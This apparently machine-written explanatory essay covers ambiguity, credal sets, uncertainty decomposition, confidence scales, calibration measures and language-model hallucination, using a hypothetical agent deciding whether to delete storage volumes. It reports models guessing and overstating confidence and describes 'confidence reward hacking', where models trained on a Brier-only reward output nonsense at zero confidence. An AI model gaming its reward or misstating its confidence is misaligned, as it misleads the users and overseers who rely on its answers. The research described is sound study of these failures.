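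Ellsberg's questions were hypothetical, and many of the people he put them to were leading economists and statisticians. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to Savage's axioms. Jacob Marschak broke them cheerfully, and Howard Raiffa did so guiltily. Savage broke his own axioms too, and Ellsberg wrote that he had been reluctant to retest him. Later experimenters often found the same pattern in ordinary subjects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), though some found it less common than people usually assume.

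### Are the common choices a mistake?

Raiffa argued that same year that they are. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin before the draw. Under plan A, heads means taking bet I and tails means taking bet IV. Under plan B, heads means bet II and tails means bet III. Anyone with the common preferences should want plan A, because it gives them the bet they like better whichever way the coin lands. Yet the plans are equally good, because each has a 1/2 chance of winning whatever color the ball is. If the ball is red, plan A wins on heads and plan B on tails. If it is black, plan A wins on tails and plan B on heads. If it is yellow, both win on tails.

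With the pair of urns, too, a person who may choose the colour can toss a coin to decide between red and black, and will then win with probability 1/2 even from the unknown urn. Ellsberg saw this and was careful not to let people choose both the colour and the urn.

Some people avoid unknown odds even when these can only help them. Suppose a bet wins if two balls, drawn with replacement from an urn containing only red and black balls, have the same colour. If a share *p* of the balls is red, the chance of winning is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 1/2 for an evenly split urn and higher for any other mixture. So an urn with an unknown mixture can't be the worse choice. In an experiment with real prizes, people still frequently picked the evenly split urn, which is hard to see as anything but a mistake.

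The mistake may come from a habit that usually serves people well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people treat the odds as something an opponent can manipulate. Outside a laboratory, someone who offers a bet on an urn of unknown contents may well have filled the urn themselves. A suspicious person with ordinary, precise credences could then make exactly the choices Ellsberg described.

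Ellsberg thought that the choices could be reasonable. Many of those who made them had studied the axioms, thought about the conflict, and decided to keep their preferences. He argued that they were responding to the quality of their information, which is distinct from the prizes and the probabilities and depends on the information's amount, type, reliability and "unanimity". He called this the *ambiguity* of the information. Ambiguity can be high even when there is plenty of evidence, if the sources are unreliable or contradict one another. Ellsberg replied to Raiffa that bringing in the coin changes the problem, or else that the preference Raiffa relied on isn't compelling once the problem has changed.

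Raiffa's argument is strong against anyone who can bet on both sides of an unknown share, because the unknown part cancels out. The maintenance agent can't do this. If it is wrong about how people name the volumes they still need, it will be wrong in the same direction about every volume called `test-copy-old`, and each deletion will add to the damage. Unknown odds can therefore expose an agent to a run of errors that would be very unlikely if the failure rate were known to be one in twenty and failures were independent from volume to volume, though this doesn't prove Ellsberg right about a single bet.

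### Credal sets

One way to represent unknown odds is with a credal set, a set of probability assignments that stands for a person's beliefs when the evidence doesn't single one out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee in which each member has precise credences. For Ellsberg's urn, every member gives red a probability of 1/3. Their probabilities for black vary from 0 to 2/3, and each member gives yellow whatever is left. When new evidence arrives, each member updates by Bayes' rule.

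The common choices then make sense for somebody who judges each bet by the committee member who thinks worst of it. Bet I has an expected value of at least $33, while bet II's could be as low as $0. Bet III's could be as low as $33, while every member values bet IV at $67. This cautious rule is one of several that theorists have proposed for credal sets.

A credal set also suits an agent whose prior is not based on counts, because a single figure such as "95%" would hide the agent's uncertainty. Suppose the maintenance agent knows only that between half and nine-tenths of the volumes on its list are unused, so its prior odds lie between 1 and 9. The name `test-copy-old` still multiplies the odds by 5, so the posterior odds lie between 5 and 45, and the credence that the volume is unused is between 0.83 and 0.98. If the agent is also guessing at how people choose names, and the likelihood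 ratio could be anything from 2 to 10, the credence range widens to 0.67–0.99.

The width of such a range doesn't always match the weight of the evidence, though. If the agent with the logs and the owner's word starts from the same uncertain prior, it also ends up between 0.83 and 0.98, because its evidence also multiplies the odds by 5. The range reflects the vague prior and doesn't reveal that one agent has checked much more than the other. Width matches weight better for urns, where more draws narrow the range of likely shares. Peden defends Henry Kyburg's proposal to measure weight by how precise the resulting probabilities are.

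Another objection is that the committee may be unable to learn. If it includes every prior strictly between 0 and 1, multiplying everybody's odds by 5, or even by a million, leaves a committee that still covers the whole range. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* reports that Roger White and Aron Vallinder argue that this inertia is a serious problem for those who adopted credal sets so that beliefs would reflect only the evidence. They can avoid it by leaving out the extreme priors, but then they have to say what evidence justified leaving those out. For an agent, a wide but limited range is probably the practical answer, though somebody still has to choose the limits.

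Hill also objects that a credal set either contains a probability or doesn't. Someone might reasonably have a credence of 1/2 in black for both urns but be less confident in it for the small-sample urn. Hill therefore uses a series of nested sets. For the small-sample urn, the innermost set might contain only 1/2, the next everything from 1/4 to 3/4, and the outermost everything from 0.01 to 0.99. The person holds the precise belief with low confidence and the vaguer ones with more. For the large-sample urn, they can hold the precise belief with high confidence too. Hill then lets the stakes of a decision determine which set to use.

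### Uncertainty from chance and from ignorance

Machine-learning researchers use a different pair of terms for the same subject. *Aleatoric* uncertainty, from the Latin word for dice, comes from chance and would remain however much anyone learned. *Epistemic* uncertainty, from the Greek word for knowledge, comes from ignorance and is usually defined as uncertainty that more data would remove. A system that could distinguish the two could use the difference to decide when more information was worth looking for.

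The standard way to separate them uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome:

$$\underbrace{H(Y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[H(Y \mid \theta)]}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\theta)}_{\text{ignorance}}$$

Here *Y* is the outcome and θ is whatever the system doesn't know about the process behind it, such as an urn's share of black balls. The chance term is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, after learning θ. The ignorance term is how much learning θ would reduce the uncertainty, on average. For either of Hill's urns, the colour of the next ball has a total uncertainty of 1 bit. With the small-sample urn, about 0.84 bits of this are chance and 0.16 are ignorance. With the large-sample urn, less than a millionth of a bit is ignorance. The equation therefore distinguishes the two urns, even though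 the credence is 1/2 for both.

Chance is harder to separate from ignorance outside an urn. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which people normally treat as chance. Somebody who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result more accurately, so some of the uncertainty was ignorance. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) concludes that the boundary between them reflects a decision about where to stop refining the analysis. It adds a third category, *ontological* uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the analyst has the right variables and categories. For example, an agent that sorts volumes into "unused" and "in use" may have no category for one that nobody reads but the law requires the company to keep.

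Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that researchers' definitions of uncertainty from ignorance contradict one another even in a very simple case, where a learner has worked out that a coin either always lands heads or never does. The learner is as ignorant as it could be if ignorance means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but it is nearly finished if ignorance means the number of possibilities left. Some researchers measure ignorance by the distance from the training data, and they would need to know what else the learner has seen.

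Definitions of chance have a similar problem. If a researcher fits a straight line to curved data, some error will remain no matter how much data there is. Some count that error as chance because no straight line could remove it, while others count it as ignorance because a curve could.

The estimates are also difficult to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Bálint Mucsányi and others in which estimates of chance and of ignorance had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. (Rank correlation is 1 when two measures put every case in the same order.) This suggests that an agent shouldn't put much trust in either label, though it doesn't prove that the distinction is meaningless, because poor estimation could explain some of the correlation. Kirchhof and colleagues think the labels are particularly unhelpful in conversation, where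 asking the user can clear up a vague request, and a gap in knowledge can start to look irreducible if several searches find nothing.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that the usual definition conflicts with the usual measure. In the proof, all the training data come from one place, where every outcome is a fair coin flip. The system has to predict an outcome in a second place, where a hidden fact, equally likely to be 0 or 1, determines the outcome. Anyone who knew the hidden fact could predict the outcome perfectly, so the equation above assigns the whole bit of uncertainty to ignorance. But the training data are unrelated to the hidden fact, so more examples from the first place would not reduce the uncertainty. By the definition, it therefore isn't ignorance, even though a single observation from the second place would remove it completely.

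Young accepts that the definition works if "more data" means data of any kind, but the methods that rely on it mostly assume more data *of the same kind*. Young therefore divides uncertainty into chance, ignorance that more of the same data would reduce, and ignorance that only a different source would reduce. The maintenance agent faces the third kind if another team is using the volume without leaving any trace in the logs, because reading more logs would not reveal this but messaging the team could.

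The boundary is gradual when a few observations do come from the second place. If one training example in a thousand does, the system needs on the order of a thousand examples before its ignorance shrinks much. Developers often estimate ignorance by training several networks and measuring how much their predictions disagree. Young also shows that this method can miss the problem altogether. Networks that have all learned to answer "50%" agree perfectly, so the estimate is zero, even though one observation would settle the question.

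*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also finds contradictions in the split and offers a replacement, but grants that it helps to know which uncertainty new data would resolve. That last point seems to be the part worth keeping, because an agent doesn't need to decide whether its doubt about a volume comes from chance or ignorance as long as it can work out which available checks would change its credence.

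### Scales that grade support separately

People who report uncertain findings to governments and doctors have had to find words for the weight of evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. Each likelihood term stands for a range of probabilities. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, which the panel assigns by judging the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how well it agrees. Hill quotes the panel's finding that 1983–2012 was "likely" the Northern Hemisphere's warmest 30-year period in 1,400 years, with "medium confidence". The two maintenance agents could both report that the volume is very likely unused, one with low confidence and the other with high.

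US intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), whose likelihood scale uses some of the same words as the IPCC's but assigns them different numbers.

| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
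| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

An event with a probability of 85% is "likely" to a climate scientist and "very likely" to an intelligence analyst. A language model trained on reports from both fields could easily mix up the two scales, so a developer who wants it to use these words should specify which scale to follow.

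ICD 203 also requires analysts to explain the basis for their uncertainty, including gaps in their information. It forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence, whereas the IPCC often puts them side by side. A reader who sees "with low confidence that an attack is likely" may think the attack is less likely, when the low confidence means that the estimate could easily move in either direction.

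Confidence levels have no numerical definition, so two experts may mean different things by "medium". Hill proposes a common scale that experts could match their levels to. Until such a scale is in use, a confidence level is most informative when the person giving it also says what they checked.

Medicine has a more explicit procedure. Panels that write clinical guidelines commonly use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates the certainty of evidence about a treatment's effects as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials normally starts at high, and evidence from observational studies at low. A panel lowers the rating if the studies had flaws that could bias them, their results conflict, they tested different patients or treatments from the ones in question, the estimates are too imprecise, or researchers have probably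 left unfavourable results unpublished. It can raise the rating of observational evidence if, for example, the effect is very large.

Most of these reasons also apply to an agent's evidence. The owner's word and the logs may conflict, and a naming rule that held at another company is indirect evidence about this one. Ninety days of logs are also a small sample if some programs use the volume only once a year.

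GRADE panels decide separately how strongly to recommend a treatment. Low certainty usually leads to a weak recommendation, but GRADE's guidance describes five situations in which a strong one may be justified:

1. The patient's life is in danger, and weak evidence suggests that a treatment would help. Doctors give vitamin K to a patient on the blood-thinner warfarin who is bleeding into the brain, for example.
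2. The benefit is uncertain but the harm or cost is not, as with whole-body scans to look for cancer in healthy people. The strong recommendation is then *against* the scan.
3. Weak evidence suggests that two options work equally well, and one is clearly safer or cheaper.
4. Good evidence shows that two options work equally well, and weak evidence suggests that one of them is more harmful.
5. Weak evidence suggests that an option with a modest benefit could do catastrophic harm.

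A strong recommendation based on weak evidence is therefore often a recommendation not to act. The maintenance agent that knows only the volume's name is close to the fifth situation, since deleting the volume saves little and cannot be undone. The agent may have a strong reason to leave the volume alone even though its evidence that somebody still needs the data is weak.

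## What calibration measures and how well language models achieve it

A careful panel can describe its evidence honestly and still assign the wrong probability to a claim. One claim isn't enough to show the mistake, because something with a 90% probability may still not happen. But with many claims, we can compare the stated probabilities with how often the claims were true. A person or system is calibrated if the two match, so that 90% of the claims made with 90% confidence are true, and 60% of those made with 60% confidence.

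Rudner and Toner illustrate this with a system that examines scans of patients' eyes and gives a probability of retinal disease. If the system is calibrated, eight in ten of the patients it puts at 80% have the disease, so a doctor can rely on its probabilities. She might order more tests for a patient at 30% but not for one at 0.1%, even though both probably don't have the disease.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

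The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, with fuller bins counting for more:

$$ECE = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert a_k - c_k \rvert$$

*N* is the total number of answers. Bin *k* contains *n*ₖ answers, with average confidence *c*ₖ, and *a*ₖ is the share of answers in that bin that are right.

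The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence in each answer and the result, where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Zero is the best possible result on both measures.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then answers another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first group and 0 in the second, so the calibration error is 0.10. For the Brier score, a right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81, so the average for the first group is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The average for the second group is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, and the overall score is 0.245.

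Now suppose another model gives the same 200 answers but reports 65% confidence in each. This matches its average accuracy, since 130 of the 200 are right, so its calibration error is 0. Its Brier score is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Both scores are better than the first model's, but a user can't tell from the second model's confidence which answers to check.

This model lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A common measure of this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A model with no discrimination scores 0.5, and one with perfect discrimination scores 1.

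| Confidence stated | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on half, 60% on half | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 65% on everything | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| 70% on half, 60% on half | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |

The last row shows the original model with each "90%" replaced by "70%". This removes the calibration error without changing which answers the model is more confident in, and it gives the best Brier score of the three. Such corrections are often possible when there are past answers to learn from. Poor discrimination is harder to fix, because if a model gives every answer 65%, changing that number cannot separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

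The Brier score responds to both qualities. When all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, it splits into three parts:

$$B = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - a)^2 \;+\; a(1-a)$$

The first part is a penalty for poor calibration, the second is a credit for separating better answers from worse ones, and the third depends only on the overall accuracy *a*. For the original model, this is 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245. The credit is small because the two groups of answers have similar accuracy, 70% and 60%.

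Calibration error also depends on bin width, since opposite mistakes inside a bin cancel. If answers at 82% confidence are right 92% of the time, and an equal number at 88% are right 78% of the time, a single bin from 80% to 90% has an average confidence and an accuracy of 85%. The measured error is zero, although the model is more confident in its worse answers.

None of these measures accounts for how a model words its answers. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that is internally 70% confident in each of 50 trivia answers, 35 of which are right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if it flatly states every answer as "The answer is X", users can't tell that three in ten are wrong.

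### Calibrated overall but blind to strength

Suppose the maintenance agent has judged 200 volumes. For 100 of them it had access logs and the owner's word, and for the other 100 it had only the volume's name. It says it is 80% sure every time. It judges 95 of the well-supported volumes and 65 of the thinly supported ones correctly. That is 160 of the 200, or 80%, so it is perfectly calibrated overall.

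The agent's confidence is nevertheless wrong for every volume on the list. It implies a 20% error rate, but the agent is wrong 35% of the time when it has only a name and 5% of the time when it has logs. The calibration error is 0.15 within each group, but the errors cancel out overall because the agent is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. If it said "65%" for the first group and "95%" for the second, its Brier score would improve from 0.16 to about 0.14.

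Calibration within groups is a stricter requirement that catches this. For every group *g* and every confidence level *c*, it requires

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence } c,\ \text{group } g) = c$$

The groups could be topics, users or kinds of evidence. In computer science, *multicalibration* means calibration within each of many groups, which may overlap. To test whether an agent's confidence ignores how strong its knowledge is, a developer could group its claims by features that are easy to record, such as how many independent sources it consulted and whether it skipped an available check.

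Calibration is hard to measure on small groups of claims. If a calibrated agent makes 25 claims at 80% confidence, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) = 0.08, so an observed accuracy anywhere from 64% to 96% would be unsurprising. A developer who sorts claims by evidence, topic and confidence at once may soon have groups this small.

Even perfect calibration within groups wouldn't distinguish the original two agents, which were both 95% sure. Each agent would be calibrated within its own group if 95% of volumes with names like `test-copy-old` were unused, and so were 95% of volumes with logs and an owner's statement like those the second agent had. Calibration within groups exposes weak support when that weakness makes an agent wrong more often than its stated confidence implies, but it doesn't measure weight or resilience.

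### When the data change

Calibration depends on the set of cases as well as the system. Suppose the agent that always says "80%" moves to a company where nine in ten volumes can be identified only by name. Its accuracy falls to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.68, which gives it a calibration error of 0.12 even though the agent hasn't changed. An agent that said "65%" for those volumes and "95%" for the rest would stay calibrated, because the move changes only the mix of volumes and not the accuracy within each group.

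The system would not stay calibrated if the new company's staff gave names like `test-copy-old` to data they still needed. Rudner and Toner call such changes *distribution shift*, and give the example of a self-driving car that was trained in San Francisco and then has to drive through snow in Boston. Developers can prepare for a shift they expect, but a system that was calibrated in testing may not stay calibrated on data that differ in ways nobody foresaw.

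Conformal prediction, a statistical method, guarantees how often its predicted ranges will contain the true value. For example, it could give a range for tomorrow's highest temperature, with a guarantee that 95 in 100 such ranges will contain the true figure. But the guarantee holds only if the new data come from the same process as the old, and it is often impossible to detect when they don't. A belief that rests on a single regularity, such as a naming habit, is probably more vulnerable to changes in that process than one with several independent supports, because a single change is enough to undermine it.

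### How well calibrated people and current models are

Psychologists measured calibration in people long before anyone measured it in language models. In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people were overconfident about hard questions and could be underconfident about easy ones. People's calibration usually improves with practice if they get feedback.

The most widely reported figures for language models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, which built it, ask each model for an answer and a confidence, so the results concern verbal confidence. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the leaderboard uses root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gaps in the bins, averages them and takes the square root. Large gaps therefore count for more than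 in ECE. For the model that said "90%" and "60%", this error would be 0.14 instead of 0.10.

*Humanity's Last Exam*, an encyclopedia entry on the test, gives Scale AI's results as of 18 February 2026:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google DeepMind) | 45.9 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with thinking (Anthropic) | 34.4 | 46 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 31.6 | 49 |
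| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4 | 67 |
| GLM 4.5 (Z.ai) | 8.3 | 79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 5.7 | 83 |

These errors are very large. A model that always gave 96% confidence but was right 46% of the time would have the same calibration error as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

When the test first came out, Scale Labs found calibration errors above 80 and accuracies below 10%. The best scores have improved since then. After a September 2026 update to the leaderboard, the top-ranked model had 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39, and the second-ranked model had 46.5% accuracy and an error of 20. These errors are root-mean-square values, which can't be smaller than the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so the second model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by at most 20 points on average.

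Calibration hasn't simply followed accuracy, though. The models in second and third place differ by less than a tenth of a point in accuracy, but the third has a calibration error of 51. Another model, which gets only 20.3% of the questions right, has an error of 34, lower than the top-ranked model's. (Sonnet 5.5, a new entry in fourth place with an accuracy of 46.1%, has no calibration figure.)

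These figures may exaggerate the overconfidence that users would meet elsewhere, because the organizers accepted a question only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple choice, did no better than chance. Filtering like this makes even a calibrated model look overconfident. If we took the answers a calibrated model gave at 80% confidence and kept only the mistakes, its accuracy on them would be zero. Newer models weren't used in the filtering, but they may well make some of the same mistakes as the models that were.

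The answer key also contains errors. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the benchmark's team partly confirmed this. When the key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer is scored as confidently mistaken. Both problems matter less when comparing models on the same questions, so the difference between calibration errors of 20 and 51 is probably real.

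Other recent results measure how often models make things up, which is related to calibration but different. Live in the Future reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a record accuracy of 57% on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the firm Artificial Analysis, and a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer. GPT-5.5 therefore answered about 38% of all the questions wrongly and declined only about 5%.

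Newer models don't always do better on such tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the model's system card (the developer's report on its abilities and risks). But *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Claude Opus 5 as more prone to hallucinations than Claude Fable 5, even though Opus 5 was partly meant to address Fable 5's shortcomings.

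### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their influential explanation of such behaviour has two parts, one about how models learn from text and the other about how developers grade them.

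The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Even a large, error-free collection of text would leave gaps in the model's knowledge. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but no pattern connects people to their birthdays, and for each person there is one right date and 364 wrong ones.

To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues turn a language model into a judge of statements. The judge calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off, and otherwise calls it an error. Its test consists half of valid statements from the same source as the training text and half of errors picked at random. The model's own error rate when it generates text then has a lower bound:

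$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid statements and possible errors, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration. If possible errors far outnumber valid statements and δ is small, the model's error rate is at least about twice the judge's. A judge that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will misclassify many, so the model will invent birthdays.

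For arbitrary facts like these, the rate of made-up answers after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which appear many times in the text. Mistakes are therefore concentrated among facts that rarely appear in the training text, at least for facts that follow no pattern.

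The kind of calibration that causes errors here, measured by δ, concerns the probabilities of pieces of text, while the rest of this discussion concerns confidence in an answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, explain this kind of calibration with the statistician Philip Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. The weakest test requires only that the average forecast match the share of rainy days. A stricter test requires that the two also match on days when the forecast is above some threshold, and the strictest requires a match at every forecast value. The theorem needs a match at just one threshold, meaning that the model produces its more probable statements as often as the training source does. A model that said "I don't know" instead of inventing dates would fail this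 test, and Kalai and colleagues think a well-behaved model should fail it, though its stated confidence could still be perfectly calibrated.

The second part of the explanation is that later training doesn't remove the habit because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average if it guesses and 0 if it declines, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gets over three-quarters of the questions wrong but is still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer. A developer who compared only their accuracy would choose o4-mini.

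Kalai and colleagues tested this on four leading models from late 2025, using a simple method to reduce guessing. The model answers each question twice and declines if the two answers conflict. The shares below are approximate because they are derived from the reported scores.

| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Declined, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
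| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The remedy removed at least a third of every model's wrong answers, and about two-thirds for three of them, but it lowered the accuracy of all four models. A leaderboard that ranked models by accuracy would therefore discourage developers from using the remedy. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state in the question how errors and abstentions count toward the score. With open rubrics, the remedy improved every model's score. The rubrics also showed that the models were overconfident without the remedy. At the two highest penalties for errors, all four would have scored better by declining every question.

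More encouragingly, the open-rubric results indicate that Claude Opus 4.5 had some ability to tell which of its answers were likely to be right. When it was instructed to make a best guess every time, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right about 27% of the time on the questions it had previously declined, compared with 55% on those it had chosen to answer.

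### Objections to the explanation

Grading that looks only at the answer gives the same point to "Paris, 99% sure" and "Paris, 20% sure". It rewards answering over declining, but it doesn't reward overstated confidence, since a model can guess and still report low confidence. This incentive explains why models answer questions they should decline. Their claims to be 96% sure need a further explanation, even if it is only that nobody trained them to give accurate numbers.

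One possible explanation, from DeVilling, is that developers train models on the preferences of human raters, who tend to like full, confident answers better than hedged ones. A model can therefore learn to sound sure regardless of what the benchmarks reward. DeVilling supports this mainly with earlier work and examples, such as a chatbot that states the exact time in Tokyo and then admits, when challenged, that it has no access to a clock. The two explanations are compatible, and neither *The Polite Liar* nor the *Nature* paper measures how much of the problem each accounts for.

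Kalai and colleagues show that most popular benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong, and that such grading would favour guessing. But their experiment doesn't test whether models would guess less if developers switched to open rubrics. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 already declined many questions under the old incentives, so developers can evidently resist those incentives to some extent.

Web search gives a model less need to guess, but Kalai and colleagues argue that some questions will always be unanswerable, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public. They also admit that open rubrics have a weakness, because real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be before it answers. A model that behaves well when someone states the penalty may not work out for itself that a mistake about a lift's weight limit is worse than one about an acronym.

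On a more technical point, *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 framework of Kalai and Santosh Vempala does not define truth separately from the source of the training text. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it produced a true sentence that Wikipedia lacked. The 2025 pretraining argument grew out of this framework but mostly avoids the problem by starting with statements already divided into valid ones and errors. It then has to assume that the training text contains no errors. Real training text always contains some, but they should only make the model's error rate higher than the bound.

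### Training a model to give calibrated confidence

If ordinary grading ignores confidence, developers can use grading that doesn't. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Suppose the model gives an answer and a confidence *c*, and receives a reward *f*(*c*) if the answer is right and *g*(*c*) if it is wrong. If its true probability of being right is *p*, its expected reward is

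$$E(c,p) = p\,f(c) + (1-p)\,g(c)$$

The reward is a proper scoring rule if the expected reward is highest when *c* = *p*, so that the model does best by reporting its real chance of being right. One example is the negative of the Brier score, where *f* = −(1 − *c*)² and *g* = −*c*². The slope of its expected reward is 2(*p* − *c*), which is positive when the confidence is too low and negative when it is too high.

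Used alone, however, this reward can favor nonsense over an honest answer. A model that has a 60% chance of being right and reports 60% confidence has an expected reward of −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24. A model that writes nonsense and reports a confidence of 0 gets 0, the highest possible reward. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) calls this *confidence reward hacking*, and its comparison shows that it happens in practice.

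Adding one point for a right answer solves the problem. The expected reward for an honest model becomes

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

which always increases with *p*, so the model gains by trying its best as well as by being honest. Mehul Damani and others had proposed this combination earlier. The size of the Brier term matters, though. If it counts double, the expected reward is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below one half, and the model does better to give up on any question it would probably get wrong.

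Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 (3B), a small open model, with these and other rewards on four sets of questions. One set came from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several supplied texts. They removed two of the texts at random, so some questions lost the evidence needed to answer them. The accuracies after training were:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
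| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. In theory, a model trained with that reward should give up on questions it has less than about a 65% chance of answering correctly, and training with it reduced accuracy even more than the double Brier term did. By the end of training, some models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The double Brier term did proportionally the most damage on hard questions, as the theory predicts. However, it did almost no harm on one collection of mathematics problems and reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another.

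Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfident models of those that kept their accuracy. This is better evidence for the effect of incentives than benchmark scores, because the experimenters changed the reward and kept the rest of the training the same. Rewarding both correctness and Brier score produced a model that was well calibrated on one of the mathematics sets. Two other small models, Qwen 3 (4B) and Gemma 4 (E2B), mostly followed the same trend, except in one case where Qwen 3 often failed to put its answers in the required format. All three models are tiny compared with the leading ones, so it is uncertain how well the results carry over to larger models.

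Developers can also choose whether to penalize overconfidence or underconfidence more. Correctness plus Brier penalizes them equally, with a loss of (*c* − *p*)². Tan and colleagues also tested a "Brier-log hybrid", in which a wrong answer at 99% confidence loses about 3.6 points instead of about 1. The larger penalty seems attractive for an agent that can delete data, and the hybrid also gave good calibration on the mathematics set where correctness plus Brier did. But on the other mathematics set, accuracy on the easy questions was 33% with the hybrid, compared with 53% with correctness alone.

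Calibration bias, the measure that Tan and colleagues use most to compare rewards, is accuracy minus average confidence. A model could score a perfect zero by stating its average accuracy as its confidence every time, as the maintenance agent did when it said "80%" about all 200 volumes. The reward itself favours distinguishing strong support from weak, but only slightly. With correctness plus Brier, the agent would earn an average of 0.64 points per volume by always saying "80%", and 0.6625 by saying "95%" or "65%" as appropriate. It could gain the same 0.0225 points by still saying "80%" every time but becoming about 1.4 percentage points more accurate.

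## Whether a language model has beliefs that can be strong or weak

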